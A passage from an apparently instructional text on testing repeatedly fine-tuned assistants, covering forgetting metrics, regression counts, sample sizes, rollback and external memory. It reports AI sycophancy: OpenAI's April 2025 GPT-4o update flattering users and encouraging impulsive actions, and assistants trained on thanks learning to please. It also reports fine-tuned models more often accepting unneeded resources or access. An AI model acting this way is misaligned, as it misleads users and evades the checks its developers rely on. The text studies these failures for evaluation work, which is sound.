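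One experiment used an image model that had learned handwritten digits from only 500 real examples. In each of 40 rounds, the model generated digits and trained on the best 10%, chosen by a judge trained on 60,000 real ones. Its score on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, reached 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a model trained on all 60,000 real images. Without the judge, the images deteriorated badly, and with weaker judges the improvement stopped early or reversed. In a similar test with a small language model that summarized news, performance rose over several rounds and then leveled off. The judge in that test had access to the right answers, because it compared the summaries with ones written by people.

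In preliminary experiments, He and colleagues also found that rewards from an external check, such as running a program or testing a puzzle solution, may avoid the decline they saw with self-derived rewards. This makes sense because a proof checker or compiler doesn't change as the model changes. But a check that never changes can still give wrong results, as Kongsilp's reader did.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is one of the longer published records from a commercial product. It describes 15 successive versions of Meta's model for AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In seven-day tests, seven of the eight versions Meta released after the public launch increased both the breadth and depth of people's engagement with the characters. The share of cases in which the model violated its instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. Repeated training on data from real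 users evidently doesn't have to degrade a model at the task its developers measure.

Meta's process involved much more human judgment than a fully automated loop. Trained annotators compared and rewrote answers, and their preferences supplied the main reward. Nie and colleagues found users' reactions too noisy to serve as the main reward. They used only two of the reactions they studied to select training examples: whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs up. They also limited any one character to 3% of the selected conversations, which guards against a lopsided training set like the one Kongsilp's models learned from.

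Engagement is also an easier target than accuracy, because the company can measure it directly. If someone keeps talking to an entertaining character, that behavior is itself a correct label for engagement. But a customer's thanks is a wrong label for accuracy if the shop has given them the wrong returns policy. By Yi and colleagues' argument, many rounds of training on such thanks would produce an assistant that is very good at getting thanked rather than at answering correctly.

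## Testing each update and deciding whether to release it

After each round of training, the furniture shop has to decide whether to replace its assistant with the new version. To decide, it needs test questions whose answers come from its policies and records, and it has to keep those questions out of the training data. It can't rely on customers' thanks, or on the training loss, which falls just as readily when the model learns wrong answers.

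### What to measure

A release test should cover five things:

- New ability, with fresh questions on the topics in the latest log.
- Old abilities, with a fixed set of questions on earlier topics and on general skills such as arithmetic and French.
- Safety behavior, such as refusing harmful requests and disagreeing with customers who are wrong.
- Changed answers, meaning questions that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong.
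- Training data, with a random sample of accepted examples that someone checks against the shop's policies.

Checking the training data can reveal problems before they show up in the test scores. The judge that chose the training data shouldn't also grade the test, because it would accept the same mistakes again.

### Measuring forgetting over several rounds

Suppose the shop trains its model on returns in round 1, deliveries in round 2 and assembly in round 3, and runs the whole test after every round. The table shows invented percentages of correct answers.

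| | Returns | Deliveries | Assembly | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55 | 50 | 40 | 85 |
| After round 1 | 70 | 52 | 41 | 84 |
| After round 2 | 76 | 80 | 45 | 82 |
| After round 3 | 66 | 74 | 82 | 79 |

In the last round, the average over the three furniture topics rises from 67% to 74%, even though returns, deliveries and arithmetic all get worse. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a separate measure for such losses. Let R(k, i) be the score on task i after round k, and let T be the number of rounds so far. Then

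backward transfer = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)]

where the sum runs over every task except the latest. Here it is [(66 − 70) + (74 − 80)]/2 = −5 points. A large negative value means that later training has damaged earlier tasks.

Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, instead compare the current score with the best one the model has ever had:

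average forgetting = 1/(T − 1) × Σ [best earlier score on i − R(T, i)]

This gives [(76 − 66) + (80 − 74)]/2 = 8 points. The results differ because training on deliveries happened to raise the score on returns from 70% to 76%, and round 3 then lowered it to 66%. Backward transfer measures the change from 70%, so it misses the fall from 76% to 70%. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) lists both measures among the main metrics for language models that keep learning.

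Neither figure includes arithmetic, because the formulas cover only what the model learned during the sequence. A deployed language model has most of its abilities before the first round, so the shop should count the original model as round zero and include the six-point drop in arithmetic.

Noisy scores also inflate average forgetting. If chance moves each score by about one point, the best of 20 scores from a model that never changed will be about 1.9 points above its true level, so the formula will give a positive value even though the model has forgotten nothing.

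### Answers that change from right to wrong

Many individual answers can also change while the average score stays stable. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compared successive releases of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and counted the questions that the old version answered correctly but the new version got wrong.

| Update | Test | Change in score | Correct answers lost |
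|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | +2.1 | 29.3% |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | −0.6 | 29.1% |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Hard mathematics (MATH) | +1.8 | 55.2% |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School mathematics (GSM8K) | +3.1 | 2.6% |

These percentages depend on the denominator. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), an early paper on the problem, divides by all the questions instead of only those the old model got right, which would lower the 29.3% to about 12%. *MUSCLE* (2024) found that more answers changed from right to wrong in updates that improved the overall score less, and most nightly updates would bring only small improvements.

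Some of the correct answers lost after an update were probably never reliable. Qwen2.5 got 1,245 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions right without working through them, and any that were lucky guesses could easily be wrong the next time. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) accounts for this by asking each model every question ten times. It divides the change in the share of correct answers by the standard error of that change, and counts the change as real only if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

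The shop could read through the lost answers. Chance is a likely explanation if they are scattered over unrelated topics, but an unlikely one if 15 of them concern mattresses.

### Testing safety behavior

Fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when every label is correct, so a fall in safety isn't enough to show that the data was bad. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) uses a control to separate the effect of bad data from that of fine-tuning itself. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions, replacing anywhere from none to all of the correct answers with subtly harmful ones. The original model refused 87% of harmful requests, compared with 79% after training on correct answers and 62% after training on harmful answers. The drop from 87% to 79% was within the margin of error, but comparing the two fine-tuned versions isolates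 the effect of the harmful answers.

Test results can also depend on whether the model reasons before it answers. With reasoning on, the version of Qwen3.5-9B whose training data was 75% harmful was only 1.2 points less likely than the control to turn down offers of extra resources or access it didn't need. With reasoning off, the same weights were 30.4 points less likely to turn them down, and the share of harmful answers to new medical questions rose from 2% to 42%. If the shop shortens or disables reasoning to save money, it has to test that configuration too.

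In a preliminary run, Kaplan's overall score across seven kinds of behavior stayed the same even though two of them had shifted, so the shop should report each kind separately. Small tests can also miss real drops. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only drops of 11 to 23 points.

### Telling forgetting from label noise

When scores fall, the pattern often suggests the cause.

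| Evidence | Forgetting | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topics that get worse | Mostly absent from the latest log | Present in the latest log |
| New wrong answers | Varied, or in the wrong language or format | The same mistakes as in the training data |
| Sample of accepted examples | Mostly correct | Many errors on the affected topics |
| Brief retraining on old examples | Often restores the ability | Doesn't correct the mistake |

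The pattern of errors can suggest the wrong cause. Training on enough bad advice about one subject can change the assistant's behavior on other subjects too, which looks like forgetting even though the labels are at fault. Training on a correctly labeled log with few questions about returns can make the assistant worse at handling returns, and this forgetting can be mistaken for label noise.

Controlled reruns give firmer evidence. The shop starts each rerun from the version before the update and uses the same requests, learning rate and number of passes through them. It changes only the labels, the replay or both. With invented scores, the results might be:

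| Version | Returns | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 80 | 85 |
| Update as first trained | 72 | 78 |
| Rerun with corrected labels | 86 | 80 |
| Rerun with replay | 73 | 84 |
| Rerun with both | 86 | 85 |

Correcting the labels raises the score on returns by 14 points, while replay raises it by one, so wrong labels caused that loss. In arithmetic, replay recovers six of the seven points lost, so forgetting is the main problem. Correcting the labels also recovers two points in arithmetic, as expected if some of the wrong labels caused large changes to shared weights.

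For this, the shop could have someone correct only a few hundred conversations from the log, then train one copy of the model on the original labels and another on the corrected ones. It should also repeat the original update with a different random seed, because the seed alone can change the results a lot, as it did in Cao and colleagues' tests of refusals.

A model can also learn too little from new data because the protection against forgetting was too strong. Chaudhry and colleagues call this failure intransigence. They measure it on the newest task by subtracting the updated model's score from the score of a model trained on all the data together. If someone has checked the labels and that reference model learns assembly well, but the updated model doesn't, the shop should weaken its KL penalty or replay less old data.

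### How many test questions are needed

Suppose the old version answers 80% of questions correctly and the shop wants to notice if the new one manages only 79%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of this size. If each version answers its own random set of questions, each set needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.80 × 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.21]/0.01² ≈ 25,600

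questions. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection. The size of the drop appears squared in the denominator, so detecting half a point takes four times as many questions.

Giving both versions the same questions is much more efficient, because hard questions then lower both scores equally. Only the questions that exactly one version gets right provide information about the difference. If their share is f, the shop needs about

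n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (f − 0.01²)/0.01²

questions, which both versions answer.

| Share that exactly one version gets right | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 32.6% (the two versions' answers are unrelated) | 25,600 |
| 16% | 12,500 |
| 10% | 7,800 |
| 3% | 2,300 |

The 16% row follows a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025). Across many pairs of models with accuracy p, the variance of the paired difference is about p(1 − p), half the unpaired variance. Two versions trained one night apart should agree more often than this rule implies.

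*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a simple test that compares the number of answers that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right. If the new version is as good as the old one, each change is equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Suppose that out of 8,000 questions, 440 answers got worse and 360 got better, a net loss of one percentage point. A fair coin would land heads at least 440 times in 800 tosses only about 0.3% of the time, so the loss is very probably real. If the shop ignored the pairing, the same loss would be only about 1.6 standard errors, and the shop would dismiss it as chance.

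Using this test on about 20,000 questions, Kübler and colleagues detected a drop of 0.3 points in a 70-billion-weight model after compressing part of its working memory. Rerunning an unchanged 8-billion-weight model, sometimes on different hardware or software, switched 1.3% to 2.8% of its answers from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A release rule that forbids any new wrong answer would therefore reject a model identical to the old one.

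They also suggest saving money by dropping questions whose results rarely change. In ten slightly randomized runs, the results for 5,604 of 12,032 questions never changed, and a test without those questions still contained 86% to 89% of the changes that compression caused. This seems risky for fine-tuning. An assistant that knows French well will answer French questions correctly in all ten runs, so those questions would be dropped, but it may lose its French after a month of training on English conversations.

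Asking each question several times helps when the model's own randomness causes much of the noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that typical pairs of models must differ by 11 points for a significant result without pairing, 8 points with pairing, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Fifty rewordings of the mattress question don't count as 50 independent questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for groups of related questions, and Kaplan treats each question and its six rewordings as a single unit.

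The shop also has to combine the results from different topics. If French questions make up 5% of the test, a ten-point drop in French lowers the overall score by only half a point. But if the shop tests 20 topics separately at the 5% level, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing has changed. Kübler and colleagues recommend pooling all the questions to detect a general decline, and separately comparing the largest drop on any topic with the largest drop that chance would produce across that many topics.

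### Small losses that add up

Suppose every release makes the assistant half a percentage point less accurate. If the shop compares the old and new versions on 1,000 questions, and exactly one version is right on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is one point. The test then flags a half-point loss about 8% of the time, barely more often than it flags a difference when nothing has changed. After 20 releases, the assistant's accuracy has fallen from 80% to 70%, even though each version looked about as good as the one before.

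The remedy is to compare every new version with a fixed early version as well as with the one before it. Even if one of those two versions is right and the other wrong on a quarter of the questions, the ten-point loss is more than six standard errors, so it is easy to detect with the same 1,000 questions. The shop has to keep the early version's answers and grade them in the same way each time, because a more lenient judge could hide the decline.

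A result of "no significant loss" is weak evidence when the test is small, so Kaplan also reports how large a change the result can't rule out. If the measured loss is 0.3 points with a standard error of one point, the 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.9 points to a gain of 1.3. The shop could require this interval to exclude a loss of more than, say, two points from the early version. Twenty successive half-point losses couldn't all pass this rule, because each update is compared with that same early version.

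Frequent releases also produce frequent false alarms. A nightly test for losses at the 5% level would raise about 18 false alarms a year even if the assistant never got worse. The shop can probably accept this, since a false alarm wastes one night's training, while a loss that the test misses stays in the model.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A bad update can pass its tests and be released if the tests don't measure what went wrong. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the case in detail.

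The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The combined model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, and no release test measured sycophancy. Some of the expert testers who talked with the model before its release said that its behavior "felt" slightly off, though they were mainly worried about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favorable results and released the model.

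The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's system prompt late that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

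The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward used. A model that has learned to please raters should do well on such a test, whether or not its answers are good. Cursor's A/B test of Composer has a similar weakness. It is unclear how much the new reward contributed to the problem, because OpenAI reported no reruns that left out one change at a time.

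OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release, to treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, and to give more weight to testers' impressions even when test results look good. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. This suggests that a team with an automated update loop should have someone talk with the model before each important release and be able to stop it. That is hard to arrange every five hours, so the team may need to test many updates automatically but release fewer of them.

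### What to do after a bad result

The shop can restore an earlier version, retrain from the original model, or stop changing the weights and store lessons outside the model.

| Choice | Main cost | What it repairs | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back | Storage for old versions | Any damage since the restored version | Good lessons are lost too |
| Retrain from the original on all curated data | Computing power, which grows with the log | Damage that built up over the rounds | Wrong labels that remain do their harm again |
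| Use an external memory | A search and a longer prompt for many requests | Missing facts and procedures | The model has to find and apply the right lesson |

Rolling back is the fastest choice and should usually come first. But if the assistant has been losing half a point per release, the previous version is almost as bad, and the shop needs a much older one. The shop should also set aside the conversations that the faulty version produced, or the restored model may learn the same faults from them.

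The shop could also roll back for only some requests. Sheng and Lu tried sending the 10% of questions that seemed riskiest to the old model. Of the three cases they reported, accuracy rose by 1.8 points in one, didn't change in another and fell by 0.3 points in the third, because the old model got some questions wrong that the new one had learned to answer. No single warning sign worked for every task and update.

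Once the shop discovers the mattress error, it can delete those conversations and retrain from the original model, which removes their influence completely. Mixing the data from all rounds also prevents the last round from overwriting what the model learned in earlier ones. In an experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, small networks learned to recognize handwritten digits in 20 tasks, each with the images rotated by a different angle. A network trained once through all the data in random order reached 83% accuracy, compared with 53% when the tasks came one after another. With five passes through the data, the figures were 89% and 43%.

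Retraining from the original model on the whole collection takes much more computation if the shop does it often. With 1,000 new conversations a day, ordinary nightly updates process 365,000 conversations in a year. Retraining every night would process about 67 million, or 183 times as many. Retraining once a month would process about 6.5 times as many as the nightly updates. The shop would still need replay to protect the model's original abilities.

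An external memory avoids forgetting in the weights because the weights never change. *Learning on the Job* tested one with an agent that attempted 97 simulated banking tasks four times each and could search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, the agent wrote a short rule about what to do in that situation, and it could search these rules later. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

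| Model | No memory | Learned only whether it had succeeded | Also saw the correct actions after a failure | Read the other model's memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4 | 10.3 | 17.0 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8 | Not tested | 39.7 | 31.4 |

Each model benefited from rules the other had written, so a company could keep its rules when it replaces its model. A fine-tuned adapter, by contrast, generally works only with the model it was trained on.

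These averages make the memory look more reliable than it was. When Mistral Large solved a task using rules based on the correct actions, it solved the same task again on the next attempt only 65% of the time. With rules based on success or failure alone, the figure was 88%, though it solved fewer tasks. The rules also helped little on tasks the agent hadn't seen. On first attempts, Mistral Large solved nine tasks with rules based on the correct actions and six without memory, even though the memory held lessons from most of the other tasks by the time the agent reached the later ones. The weakness on new tasks may matter less to the shop, whose customers ask many of the same questions every week.

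The experiment used perfectly accurate feedback, ran each condition once and covered only banking. The researchers also work for the company that makes the memory system. With real customers, an agent might well take "great, thanks" as confirmation and record a false rule that the shop takes back unwrapped mattresses. It would then repeat the error in every later conversation where it retrieved the rule. The shop could at least search the memory for "mattress" and delete the rule, which it can't do with a model's weights.

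A memory also needs regression tests, because a new rule can interfere with an old one. *Is One Score Enough?* (2026) adapts backward transfer to memory by repeating each earlier task after a given number of later changes to the memory and comparing the scores.

The returns policy probably belongs in an external data store anyway, because the shop can look it up and may change it next season. Fine-tuning is better suited to skills that are hard to write as rules, such as noticing that a customer has misunderstood an answer.
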